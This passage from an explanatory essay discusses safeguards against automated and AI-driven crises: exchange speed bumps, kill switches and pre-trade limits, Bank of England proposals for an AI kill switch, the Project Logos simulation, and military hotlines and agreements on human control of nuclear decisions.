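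Other speed bumps delay only orders that trade against a posted quote, which gives the trader who posted it time to cancel. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected a Cboe plan of this kind because it was not convinced that the plan treated traders fairly. Market makers could also post attractive quotes and use the delay to withdraw them whenever a large investor tried to trade.

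A speed bump on one exchange can shift trading costs to another. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* describes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which the delay concentrates informed trading on the faster exchange. Market makers there may then need wider spreads, so a study of only the slower exchange would overstate the benefit. A regulator could avoid this shift by applying the same auction or delay to every exchange that trades the share.

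### Limits and off switches for AI

Pre-trade limits block orders that are too large, too far from the market price or sent too fast. A kill switch cancels a program's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to have both. Since 2011, American brokers have had to check orders before sending them to an exchange. In 2013 the US securities regulator fined Knight Capital $12 million for inadequate controls.

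If Knight's losses built up evenly, switching off the faulty server after five minutes would have cut them from $460 million to about $50 million. But a kill switch works only if someone notices the problem, and Knight's staff had overlooked 97 emails. A limit on the number of shares each customer order could generate would have stopped the server automatically. Such limits add little delay, because software can check an order in millionths of a second.

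Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England argued in 2024 that trading algorithms need internal stop limits as well as human oversight with a kill switch. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall added that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for any harm the difference causes. This would give managers a reason to test the model as long as the people harmed can trace the harm to them, but no single manager is to blame for a panic that involves 50 firms' programs.

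Firms already limit most of their AI agents. Business Quarter reports that in the Bank of England's 2026 survey, 46% of firms used agents that act within set restrictions and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants stronger safeguards as firms give agents more authority.

The Bank is also considering controls for the whole market. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether regulators need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to check every action an agent takes. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had called for an AI kill switch. No such rule exists for markets yet.

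A switch that stops only AI could make a fall in share prices worse. Suppose there are orders to sell 100,000 shares and orders to buy 80,000, and AI programs placed half of the sell orders and three quarters of the buy orders. Switching them off leaves orders to sell 50,000 shares and buy 20,000, so the proportion of shares for sale that have a buyer drops from 80% to 40%. The switch would help if the AI programs were mostly selling, but regulators would have to know that within minutes. An ordinary circuit breaker avoids the problem by stopping all buying and selling together.

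Members of an advisory group of banks, technology companies and academics similarly warned that a kill switch could shut down payments along with the system it was meant to stop, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They also thought that AI agents might act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. Some members doubted that these problems were new compared with older algorithmic trading.

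Simulations could help regulators test such rules before a crisis. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to look for the conditions that make the models act alike, examine how they behave under stress and test ways to change that behaviour. The project was still under way in late November.

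The comparison with fixed rules fills a gap in the earlier experiments. The results will still depend on the models and prompts, so Logos is probably more useful for comparing safeguards, for instance by running the same shock with and without a halt.

Members of Parliament called for stress tests designed for AI-driven shocks, not only simulations. Breeden replied in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its broader tests of the financial system.

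### Hotlines and promises

Armed forces have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both sides at once, so their leaders need a way to reach each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. In the earlier example, decision aids left B's leaders one hour to respond to a warning. With a hotline, they could use ten minutes of that hour to ask A whether the warning was a mistake.

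A hotline can't make anyone answer or tell the truth. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. An attacker also has a strong reason to deny the attack. Hotlines are therefore more useful for accidents, such as a faulty sensor or a program that has gone further than its government intended.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement matters because two rivals share it, but it covers only the last step. Software could still identify an apparent attack, rank the responses and recommend a launch, and a leader with minutes to decide might simply approve it.

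The February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, addressed a wider range of military uses. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its 20 principles, and the United States and China did not. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

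| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers and price limits | Everyone who trades on the exchanges | Exchanges, which apply them automatically |
| Batch auctions and speed bumps | Traders on venues that choose to use them | The venue and its regulator |
| Pre-trade limits and kill switches | EU firms that use trading algorithms; US brokers must have pre-trade limits | Regulators, by inspection or after a failure |
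| Market-wide AI kill switch | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Hotlines | Governments that agreed to maintain them | Each side can test the line |
| 2024 US-Chinese statement | Nobody legally | Neither side can inspect the other's systems |
| 2026 summit principles | Nobody legally | No inspectors |

Military promises to make programs wait for approval are hard to check because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a program has an approval step. A government could remove that step with a software update and restore it before an inspection.

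Governments that want to keep their software secret can still agree on rules for conduct that the other side can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their ships and aircraft from dangerous manoeuvres near each other, and each navy could observe whether the other complied. In 1988 the two countries agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Satellites can detect unannounced launches, and the notice makes it less likely that a warning system, or the people relying on it, will mistake a test for an attack. A similar rule for large exercises with autonomous drones would give the other side time to think without revealing either side's software.
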